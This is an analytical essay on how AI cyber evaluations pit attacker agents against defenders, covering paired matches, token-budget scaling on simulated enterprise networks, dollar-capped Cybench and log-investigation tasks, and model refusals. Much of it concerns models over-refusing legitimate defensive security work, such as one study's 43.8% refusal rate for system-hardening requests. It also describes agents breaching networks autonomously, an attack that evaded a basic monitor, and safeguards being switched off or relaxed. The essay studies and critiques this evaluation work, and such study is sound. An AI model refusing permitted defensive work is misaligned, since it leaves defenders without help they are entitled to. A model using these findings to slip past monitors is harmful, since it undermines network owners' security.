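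The only intended difference between the teams was the model. Against GPT-5, the company's own model, alias1, won on two machines, drew on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, drew on five and lost on two. Both teams had the same machines, clock, scaffold and access rules, so the matches are a reasonable comparison of models, though a poor one of attack with defence. A team can win a machine through flags, uptime or its opponent's mistakes, and all of these count equally as wins. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that successful attacks were rare and that defenders often damaged their own services.

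Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also set CAI, running the alias1 model, against four other agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the two easiest machines. The programs differed in model, scaffold, tools and number of fresh attempts. They report that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best program, but CAI's figure is its best score on each machine over four matches, while each rival's comes from its single match against CAI. The best of four runs will usually beat a single run even when the agents are identical.

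A third trial examined what happens when a team's attacker and defender share information. In *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026), by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez, Balassone and colleagues, a language model reads an agent's log and maps the target. The points on the map are things the agent has found, such as services and flaws, and the lines between them are possible moves. An algorithm treats the map as a game between an attacker and a defender and calculates the best strategy for each. A language model turns the result into short advice, which goes into the agent's instructions and is updated about every five interactions.

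Every team in this trial used alias1, and the matches took place on Cowsay and Pingpong, the two easiest CAIBench machines. The table shows how often teams with different kinds of guidance won and lost against a team without guidance. The remaining matches were draws.

| Guidance | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defender only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
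| Both, with separate maps | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
| Both, with one shared map | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

Guiding the defender seems to have helped more than guiding the attacker. Over both machines, teams with a guided defender won about 17 matches and lost 9, while teams with a guided attacker won 11 and lost 14. The samples are small, and chance could produce either record. The reported sample size is 25 matches for each pairing, but most of the percentages fit samples of between 17 and 22.

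The researchers' main claim is that a team with a shared map beats an unguided team by about 1.8 to 1 and a team with two separate maps by 3.7 to 1. Each ratio comes from the machine where it was higher. Over both machines, the team with a shared map won about 19 matches and lost 13 against the unguided team, which is weak evidence of an advantage. It won about 20 and lost 6 against the team with separate maps, which is unlikely to be luck.

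Even so, it is unclear what produced the advantage. The agents with a shared map also shared their whole working context, and the two teams' machines are identical. The defender has root access to its own machine and can read the code there, so whatever it finds also applies to the machine its partner is attacking. Sharing may have given the attacker the inside view that the rules were meant to deny it. Sharing can also help the defender, since any way the attacker finds into the opponent's machine is a flaw that its partner should patch. This inequality of prior knowledge is easy to miss because the rules give both teams the same access.

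The researchers also write that their teams competed "under identical tooling and budgets". The time limit and the executing model were the same, but drawing the map and writing the advice took extra calls to a language model, which the unguided team did not make. A fairer comparison would have given the unguided team the same number of extra tokens to use in another way, such as reviewing its own log.

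In the group's trials on larger networks, teams no longer both attacked and defended. A single attacker had more time and sometimes used a different model from the defender's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides, then replaced the defender with a small model, alias2-mini. On one set of ranges, alias2-mini denied the attacker as many flags as Opus 4.6 did, but it captured none when it was the attacker.

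On the enterprise network, the small model's defence failed. It noticed the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place, but it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. In a summary of these trials, Mayoral-Vilches mentions the tenfold speed and says the small model matched the larger one's results, but doesn't mention the 11 machines. Detection speed is a poor measure of successful defence, as a single patch was in the Hack The Box matches.

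### The reply to claims of attacker advantage

Balassone and colleagues present their matches as a counterpoint to researchers who argue that AI currently favours attackers. They list four of those researchers' arguments: an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must stop them all; repairs are slow and costly, as in hospitals; attackers can tolerate failure and try again; and defenders have to be reliable and keep systems running.

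They reply that neither role has a significant lead once defence has to keep the service up, and that attackers often ran out of time while defenders closed off flaws quickly. They attribute slow repair to how organisations work. They say the matches isolate the difficulty of each role by putting both on the same target at the same moment. They don't claim that the result applies to every real setting or that defenders lose their structural disadvantages in older systems.

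Requiring defenders to maintain uptime cut their success by more than half, which supports the worry about reliability in the last of the four arguments. The matches also bear on the first argument, since only seven of 46 defenders patched, kept everything running and kept the attacker out.

This design can't test the two arguments about slow repair and repeated attempts, because patches took effect at once and each attacker got only one 15-minute run per machine. The defenders were also fast partly because of the rules. Both sides started at the same moment, but the defenders already had the password while the attackers had to begin with a scan.

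For the same reason, the matches do not isolate how difficult each role is. Balassone and colleagues suggest that language models are better suited to defence because they recognise patterns more readily than they invent new ones. That may be true, but an agent that can read the source code should find flaws more often than one that can't, whatever its architecture, and the matches can't distinguish between the two explanations. Giving the code to both roles, or to neither, could test this.

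The design supports the narrower finding that Claude Sonnet 4, with root access, 15 minutes and some human help, probably patched at least one flaw more often than it broke into the same kind of machine from outside. When it patched a flaw, it usually disrupted the service. The drop in the defenders' success from 54% to 15% is the most solid result in the study, because both figures come from the same runs scored under different definitions of success, so no difference in budget can explain it.

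Balassone and colleagues recommend recording how long each side takes to succeed and adding realistic delays to repair. Nobody can do this on the original machines' platform, because Hack The Box closed it in June 2025. Newer work on other targets suggests that neither side has a consistent advantage. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI systems on attack and repair, and which task they did better varied with the environment, the system and the type of flaw. Some repairs that passed the first checks failed against later attacks.

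## The UK AI Security Institute's ranges: large attack budgets and no defender

The Hack The Box matches had no token cap, but a 15-minute clock stopped many attackers partway through. AISI instead gives an agent up to 100 million tokens and records how far it gets as it uses them, with nobody defending the target. The results are probably the best public evidence of how much extra compute helps an attacker. They have also persuaded some readers that security comes down to outspending attackers, but that is also a claim about defence, which these tests don't include.

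### How success grows with the token budget

Inference scaling is the rise in a model's success rate as it gets more inference compute. To measure it, an assessor sets a high token cap and records how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The same runs give the success rate under every lower cap, since a run that succeeded after 8 million tokens would have failed under a cap of 5 million. This works only if the agents would behave the same way under the lower cap, and an agent with access to its remaining token count might hurry when it had few tokens left.

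AISI and Irregular each did this with part of their private test suites, on models released in or before November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. AISI also gave the agents a compaction tool, which condenses earlier work so that a long run fits within the text a model can read at once. An agent rereads its history at every step and each reading counts toward the limit, so if the history averages 100,000 tokens, 50 million tokens allows only about 500 steps.

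The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than assessors usually allow. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Older models gained less from extra budget because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks.

AISI found that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

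success rate at T tokens = success rate at T₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and a 50% success rate would take about 650 million in total. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. AISI says its samples are big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the rates precisely.

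Whether a model has reached its plateau depends on how strictly an assessor defines one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, converted the difference into points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and counted anything below one point as a plateau. None of the ten models had plateaued on AISI's 71 CTF tasks at a cap of 50 million tokens. This test is demanding because each model makes 355 runs, five per task, and two more successes in the last doubling of tokens are enough to count as continued growth. The result shows that a 50-million-token cap still cuts off some successes, but perhaps not many.

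McFadyen and colleagues also compared generations of models. Newer models did better on the CTF tasks mainly by solving harder ones and solving them more reliably, and they used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. They tend to outperform older models at large budgets, so a paired trial that sets a new model against an older one on a small budget may hide much of the difference.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Assessors often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a given probability (80% for AISI). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the most advanced models on cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate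 what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one.

AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable over time, and stated that this understates what the best models can do. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the cap would also have pushed success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. A low cap is fine for tracking a trend, but the scores don't measure the most a well-funded attacker could achieve.

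### Cost per success and the choice of a cap

A single run with a large budget is affordable. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Costs add up when many tasks are each run several times, so an assessor still has to choose a budget limit.

Irregular proposes cost per success as a guide, meaning the total cost of all attempts (here, fresh runs) divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at one task. One succeeds after 4 million tokens, two after 8 million, one after 20 million and one after 45 million, while the other five never succeed. These runs give the following figures under four caps.

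| Cap (million tokens) | Successes in 10 runs | Tokens used in all runs (million) | Tokens per success (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 160 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 | 335 | 67 |

With a very small token cap, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so the cost per success is high because it includes all the failed runs. Raising the cap lets more runs finish, which lowers the cost per success. Beyond some point it rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task at all. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their data on difficult challenges.

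AISI suggests that assessors look for the lowest point of this curve, to estimate capability well without using more tokens than necessary. That advice seems to me to mix two aims. The lowest point is the cap an attacker would choose if it could restart freely and wanted to use the fewest tokens per success. In the table, that cap is 10 million tokens, and the agent succeeds in 30% of runs, but it reaches 50% with a larger cap. An assessor who wants to know what the model can do at all needs a cap well past the lowest point. The curve also describes attacks on a passive target. If a failed run alerts a defender, who then closes the way in, restarting becomes less attractive and the attacker's best cap probably rises.

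An attacker's success depends on how it divides its tokens as well as how many it has. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs sharing the same total, but not on the cyber tasks. On the nearest equivalent, a set of command-line tasks called TerminalBench, splitting the full budget raised average success from 65.7% to 72.0%. Splitting helped only when the total was close to the 10-million-token cap, because a run must reach a certain length before it can achieve anything. It also helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

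### Checking one's own work, and the length of the task

AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues provide some support for AISI's conclusion. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions raised success by 9.3 points when models received no feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct.

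An attacker usually knows whether it has got in, and AISI's agents also learned when they had completed a task. A defender can confirm that a patch stops the attack it has just tried, but it can't confirm in the same way that no other attack would work. In paired trials, extra tokens may therefore help attackers more than defenders. This is a guess, but Kassianik and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence tasks helps to test it.

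AISI's second finding concerns the length of tasks. Across 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, the tokens an agent needs follow a power law in the time a skilled person needs:

tokens needed = k × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. For each task, AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs do not explain the pattern. This leaves out tasks that no model solved, which are likely to include some of those that need the most tokens.

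AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted exponent allows unless "thousands" means hundreds of thousands. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week needs only 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, so a billion tokens for the week implies about 400,000 for the minute. The exponent is therefore the safer guide to how token use grows with task length.

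If the law holds for both sides of a paired trial, assessors can use it to set rough, unequal token caps. If an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours and the repair would take one hour, the attacker would need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as the defender for the cap to bind equally on both. Giving each side 5 million tokens would cut off far more attackers than defenders, just as a ten-minute limit favoured the defender of the web server. The law does not cover how long real attackers and defenders get, and AISI reports wide variation around the trend.

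### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes its layout and collects its results. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts on an ordinary machine inside the network, without passwords, and has to complete 32 steps. It must steal passwords, move between machines, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy an internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

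Each run is capped at 100 million tokens. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. According to AISI, no model finished the range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With a 10-million-token cap, then, no model would have finished it, including the ones that now do so regularly.

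The table shows how many runs finished all 32 steps in AISI's reports from 2026.

| Report | Model | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5, early version | 2 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights. By July, four publicly released closed models had also finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between their 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. The trend across several models is much stronger evidence than any single comparison.

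The evidence on plateaus is mixed. AISI reported in April and May that the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, using the newer version of Mythos Preview, found that three of five models were still improving but two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview plateaued at a high level, perhaps partly because a run that has completed all 32 steps of the range cannot progress further.

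The range is easier than a real company network. AISI says that its ranges begin once the attacker has initial access and lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The Last Ones also contains a route that its designers planted. Crosley points out that noise is risky for a real attacker, because each alert gives the defender a chance to respond.

The enterprise network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used also had planted weaknesses, such as default passwords. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender there cut the attacker's gains by nearly half, while adding the smaller model did not reduce them.

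### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy to be a harder range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as an enterprise network with no planted attack route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, again with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security of the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

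Both models used about $10 of compute per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mostly because it finished sooner. With a limit of 24 hours per run, at least half of its runs would still have succeeded, while at least half of GPT-6 Astra's would have failed. With a limit of six hours, about the length of a session in *Synthetic APTs*, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would probably have failed too, although its fastest would have finished with 42 minutes to spare.

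The phrase "completed runs" also leaves open whether other runs by GPT-6 Astra ended early, and why. A run that stops because of a technical fault can reasonably be left out of the count, but a run that reaches its cap normally counts as a failure.

The defence budget in Zero Energy was five months of work by human experts, all of it before the attack. Comparing that work with the attacks' median cost of $168 would overstate how much cheaper attack is, because much of the time went on building the network itself, and an error in the router's settings gave the models extra access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Even so, the models got through a carefully designed network every time, so good design is probably weak protection against attackers at this level if nobody responds to intruders.

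In April, AISI said it was building ranges with a more active defence, including monitoring, protective software on each machine and real-time response to incidents. As of October, Crosley judged that AISI had come closest to testing against real defences in an exercise on its own research platform, reported in July. A model found a five-step attack on a test copy of the platform for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced monitor correctly flagged some of it as anomalous. A defence also has to respond to what it detects, and this single exercise can't show whether a response would have stopped the attack.

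### Does security mean outspending the attacker?

The software writer Drew Breunig drew a much broader conclusion from AISI's first results on The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reasoned that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, the owner of a system has to spend more tokens finding them than attackers will. Breunig wrote, "You don’t get points for being clever. You win by paying more," and compared this to cryptocurrencies in which success depends on raw computation.

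Breunig estimated that one run by Mythos Preview cost $12,500. Crosley argues that this was far too high, because it prices all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, when most of an agent's tokens are text it reads. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, whose runs cost about $85 each, which suggests that a Mythos Preview run cost a few hundred dollars. The correction does not weaken Breunig's main argument, since cheaper tokens help both attackers and defenders. Breunig had allowed for this, and for the possibility that models would reach diminishing returns.

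A more serious difficulty is that AISI measured only attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, its curves show how F(A, D) changes as the attacker's budget A rises while the defence D stays as the designers left it. Breunig's rule concerns the balance between A and D, which an experiment that holds D fixed cannot reveal. AISI's results show that attackers benefit from more tokens, but not how much a defender would have to spend to cancel that benefit.

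The ten-flaw illustration suggests that the budget a defender needs is rarely just slightly more than the attacker's. If the attacker spends 1 unit and the defender spends 2, the attacker still wins about 59% of the time, because both budgets are small and the defender misses many of the flaws. If the defender spends 4, even an attacker who spends 8 wins only 17% of the time.

This depends on whether a model searching for flaws eventually stops finding new ones. antirez, the pen name of the programmer who created the Redis database, argues that it does. A computer that keeps guessing will eventually solve a cryptocurrency's puzzle, but a model that keeps reading the same code runs out of different paths to explore. After that, its capability is the limit. antirez's example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several weaknesses combine. In antirez's tests, weak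 models sometimes flagged one of the weaknesses but never understood how they fitted together, and antirez argues that more tokens would not have helped.

AISI's data partly support this view. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On the shorter CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap, at least by McFadyen and colleagues' strict test. So more tokens help up to a point that depends on the model and the task. Past that point, a defender with a weaker model cannot catch up by buying more, as when one of the ten flaws was beyond the defender's reach.

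Another reply to Breunig is that each attacker has to do its own search, while a defender has to search only once because one repair stops all of them. This saves the defender effort, but the defender also has to withstand everyone who attacks. In the ten-flaw illustration, a defender who spends 1 unit faces a 30% chance of a break-in from a single attacker who spends 0.1. If a hundred such attackers search independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 99%. If the defender spends 4 units, the chance is about 2% with one attacker and 17% with a hundred. Searching once for all attackers is therefore a strong advantage only if the search is thorough. The hundred attackers would be less of a threat if they all used the same model and kept finding the same flaws.

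Companies that use the same software can share the cost of searching it for flaws. If a thousand companies use the same open-source library and each contributes $100, they can pay for a $100,000 search that none of them would fund alone. Breunig makes this point, as does Willison (2026), quoted by Crosley. Breunig adds that a flaw in a popular library is worth more to attackers, who will spend more to find one. Both budgets grow with the number of users, so pooling helps defenders most when users install repairs before an attacker can exploit the flaw widely. Pooling also depends on companies contributing, and each has an incentive to leave that to the others.

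Breunig remarks that the market value of an exploit fixes the cost of security, which suggests a more useful rule for defenders than outspending attackers. An attacker who wants money will stop when the expected cost of a success exceeds what the victim is worth, so the defender aims to raise the cost per success above that value. This may take much less than the attacker's total budget or much more. Attackers who work for a government may not care about the price.

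Tokens may not be the defender's scarcest resource. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for its whole project on its own platform, including a code review that produced many reports. Picking out the important reports took the judgement of AISI's most experienced engineers.

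## Cybench and Boss of the SOC: the same dollar cap for attack and defence

AISI tested how extra compute affects attackers but not defenders. Kassianik and colleagues tested both. Between May and July 2026 they ran a range of AI models on hacking challenges and on investigations of past break-ins, with the same scaffold and the same kind of dollar cap. They conclude that a bigger budget helps attackers steadily and helps defenders much less. This would fit the guess that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as an attacker usually can. Of the four models they compared at two caps, two fit their conclusion, one shows the opposite, and the fourth has no usable result on attack.

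### The tasks and the cap

The attack tasks come from Cybench, a set of 39 CTF challenges from four hacking competitions. An agent gets a command line and a Python interpreter, and succeeds if it submits the right flag. Most models made 117 attack runs, three fresh runs per challenge, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's score is based on 114.

The defence tasks come from Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a contest that Splunk, a maker of log-search software, created for security staff. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation for intrusions. Contestants receive the logs of two attacks on a fictitious company, a website defacement and a ransomware infection, and answer questions about what happened. The questions in samsclass.info's *Boss of the SOC v1*, a set of exercises based on the contest, include how many different passwords an attacker tried and how many seconds passed between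 the attacker finding the right password and logging in with it.

Kassianik and colleagues used 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. They ran each model on every question three times, starting fresh each time, for 93 defence runs per model. The agent can search the logs free of charge. It can also make a few calls to outside services, such as web search and a company that sells old domain registration records. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint, and a right answer then earns fewer points.

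Inspect, the testing software, capped most runs at $2.10. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of Inspect's documentation, the software calculates a run's cost from its tokens and a price list, checks the total each time the agent calls the model, and stops the run once the total exceeds the limit.

The $2.10 cap was the same for both roles, but it covered only spending on the model, not anything the agent bought. Attackers had nothing to buy, while a defender could buy registration records up to three times at $1.29 each, so a single question could apparently cost about $6.

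### Replaying finished runs under a lower cap

Kassianik and colleagues estimated the effect of a smaller budget mostly by rescoring finished runs, as AISI did with tokens, rather than running new trials. They counted a run as a failure if it had spent more than $0.80.

Replaying compares each run with itself under different caps. If an assessor instead ran the model afresh under each cap, part of any difference would come from ordinary variation between runs, which can be large.

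The agents did not know their cap, so it is reasonable to assume that the model's own spending would have been the same at $0.80. That assumption is much less reasonable for purchases, which the replay counts. Buying a single $1.29 record makes a correct defence answer count as a failure at $0.80, however little the model itself had spent. A security team with 80 cents for each question would tell its agent not to buy the record. The replay may therefore make defenders look worse at the low cap than they would have been, and exaggerate how much they gain from the higher one.

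A replay also cannot raise a cap, only lower it. DeepSeek v4 Pro's attack runs already had a cap of $0.75, so replaying them at $0.80 changed nothing, and its gain of zero does not show whether more money would have helped.

The table gives the scores at $0.80 and at the full budget, which was $2.10 except in those DeepSeek v4 Pro attack runs. Attack scores are the share of runs that found the flag, and defence scores are the share of points earned. The brackets show 95% intervals, which Kassianik and colleagues computed by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random.

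| Model | Attack at $0.80 | Attack at full budget | Gain in points | Defence at $0.80 | Defence at full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 [0.0, 6.0] | 74.1% | 81.0% | 6.9 [1.6, 13.6] |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 [10.3, 29.1] | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 [0.0, 7.1] |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 [4.3, 17.1] | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] |
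| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | none possible | 73.8% | 77.8% | 4.0 [0.0, 9.6] |

### Which side wins?

The gap between the two scores favours attack for some models and defence for others. GPT-5.5 looks better at attack, by 17.4 points at $0.80 and 13.0 at the full budget. Opus 4.8 looks better at defence, by 35.7 points at $0.80 and 19.5 at the full budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash looks almost even at $0.80, with attack 3.1 points ahead, but attack leads by 13.3 at the full budget. A test of one model at one cap could therefore have shown a large advantage for either side.

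Subtracting the defence score from the attack score is not valid in any case, because the two percentages measure different things. Kassianik and colleagues also report how often the defenders eventually gave the right answer, ignoring points and hint penalties. By that measure, GPT-5.5's defence score is 90.3%, and attack's lead at the full budget shrinks from 13.0 percentage points to 3.7. The gap depends just as much on the choice of tasks. If Cybench had ten more challenges that no model could solve, GPT-5.5's attack score would drop to about 75%, below its defence score.

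Comparisons between models on the same task are sounder because they don't require a common scale for attack and defence. At the full budget, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.7 points on attack (interval 9.4 to 30.8) and lost to it by 12.8 points on defence (0.9 to 27.4). GPT-5.5 was therefore the stronger attacker and Opus 4.8 probably the stronger defender, but these results don't show that either model attacks better than it defends.

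The gains from a larger budget are also hard to compare, because a score close to 100% has little room to rise. Opus 4.8 started at 55.6% on attack and 91.3% on defence, so it could not have matched its 18.8-point attack gain on defence. A rough correction is to divide each gain by the number of points the model was missing at the smaller budget. This gives 42% on attack and 30% on defence for Opus 4.8, and 31% and 27% for GPT-5.5. Both models still gained more on attack, but not by much. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a wide difference, with 43% on attack and nothing on defence.

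Newer models make this worse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Claude Mythos has completed every task in Cybench. The benchmark can still measure how much such a model spends to complete the tasks, but a larger budget can't raise its score.

### Doubling the defender's cap

Kassianik and colleagues ran one direct test of a larger defence budget, with new runs instead of a replay. They doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval for the gain from −4.9 to +6.9 points. The number of right answers fell by one, and tool calls rose from 4,450 to 4,938.

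This is weak evidence that money doesn't help defenders, because few runs came near the $2.10 cap and raising it could hardly have changed much. The 93 runs under that cap cost $43.50 altogether, an average of 47 cents each. The 93 runs under the $4.20 cap cost less, $39.29 altogether and 42 cents each. The replay had already shown that every answer that earned points had cost $0.80 or less.

Every defence run also had a limit of 250 messages, counting the model's turns and the results of its tool calls. Eight of DeepSeek v4 Flash's 93 runs hit that limit under the lower dollar cap, and 14 did under the higher one. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have held back models that make many calls. The attackers had the same dollar cap but probably no message limit, since DeepSeek v4 Flash went on solving Cybench challenges after more than 800 tool calls in a run. Repeating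 the test without the message limit would be cheap and more informative about defence than doubling the dollar cap was.

The interval is also wide enough to include a gain of 6.9 points, the same gain GPT-5.5 made on defence between $0.80 and the full budget. With 31 questions of unequal value, a test can easily miss an improvement of that size.

Raising the reasoning effort had a similar effect to doubling the cap. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% on defence at high effort, at a cost of $64.57, and 81.0% at its standard setting, at a cost of $56.42.

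### Is defence a matter of choosing the right searches?

Kassianik and colleagues explain their results by what an extra dollar buys each side. An attacker who has gone down a wrong path can spend it on more commands and another approach, one of which may eventually work. A defender often spends it on more log searches after missing the important field or event, and these searches do not find what it missed. On this view, a defender's success depends on choosing good searches early, reading the logs correctly and paying for outside information only when it would change the answer.

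Opus 4.8 made about 6 tool calls per defence run and earned 93.9% of the points. GPT-5.5 made about 16 and earned 81.0%, DeepSeek v4 Pro made about 36 and earned 77.8%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and earned 73.0%. The strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 calls.

These counts can't establish that searching less causes success, because a model that is stuck will keep searching. If DeepSeek v4 Flash searches for longer because it gets stuck, telling it to search less would not help.

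GPT-5.5 does not fit the explanation. The larger budget raised its defence score by 6.9 points and its attack score by only 2.6, the opposite of what Kassianik and colleagues describe. Its attack score was already close to the maximum at $0.80, which explains the small attack gain but not the defence gain. Some of the defence gain may come from purchases of $1.29 records that the replay counted as failures at the lower cap. If so, GPT-5.5 fits the explanation better than it seems to, but the replay is then measuring the price of records rather than the value of reasoning. If not, one of the two leading models in the comparison does benefit from spending more on an investigation.

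*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence. It tested models from Meta, OpenAI and others on multiple-choice questions about malware and reports on hacking groups. Models that reason at length before answering did not gain the advantage there that they have in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained these models to reason about security analysis. The explanation about searches does not apply to this test, because the questions came with the relevant logs or reports. Their explanation also implies that the weak return on compute may be temporary, and developers have had more than a year since then to train on such material.

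### Refusals as a hidden handicap

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with hacking and add filters that block suspicious requests. In a paired trial, these safeguards mostly limit the attacker. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of them and scored 9.4%. On defence, Fable 5 refused only 5 of 93 runs and scored 88.4%, while Sol refused none and scored 91.4%. Reading logs evidently doesn't trigger the safeguards often.

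At face value, Sol's scores put defence 82 points ahead of attack. Around July 20 the team's account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification scheme, which gives vetted defenders fewer automatic refusals for work such as finding flaws and analysing malware. When the team reran the model on July 23 under the same cap, it scored 87.2% on attack and 78.8% on defence, an 8-point lead for attack.

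Verification can't explain all of the change. Sol's defence score fell by 12.6 points although refusals had never affected it. The defence scores of the smaller models, Terra and Luna, fell by 14.2 and 12.5 points, and Luna's attack score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the differences to verification alone, and warn that the date and OpenAI's own systems may also have changed between the runs. All three models lost more than 12 points on defence within ten days under an unchanged cap. Each of these losses is larger than the defence gain of any model in the replay from the larger budget, and larger than the attack gains of two of the three.

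Refusals also distort costs. All 117 of Sol's first attack runs together cost $1.55, because a refusal ends a run almost at once. Sol therefore had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model, at $0.42 against $1.16 for GPT-5.5, even though it was nearly useless as an attacker.

Refusals should count as failures in a test of what a customer with an ordinary account can do with one company's model, but not in a test of how capable the model is or what criminals can do, since criminals can choose a different model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused none of its 117 attack runs and solved 86% of them.

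An assessor who gets past a model's safeguards on one kind of task may still be blocked by them on another. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with its usual safeguards, and 2.0% with the access that OpenAI recommends for most defenders. A specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Sol's 87.2% on Cybench therefore doesn't show how it would respond if asked to attack a live system.

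Refusals can also handicap defenders whose job goes beyond reading logs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. In a trial where the defender has to harden machines, as in the matches on Hack The Box, the defender could lose points because of refusals, and an assessor would put the loss down to lack of skill.

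### Remembered answers and earlier findings

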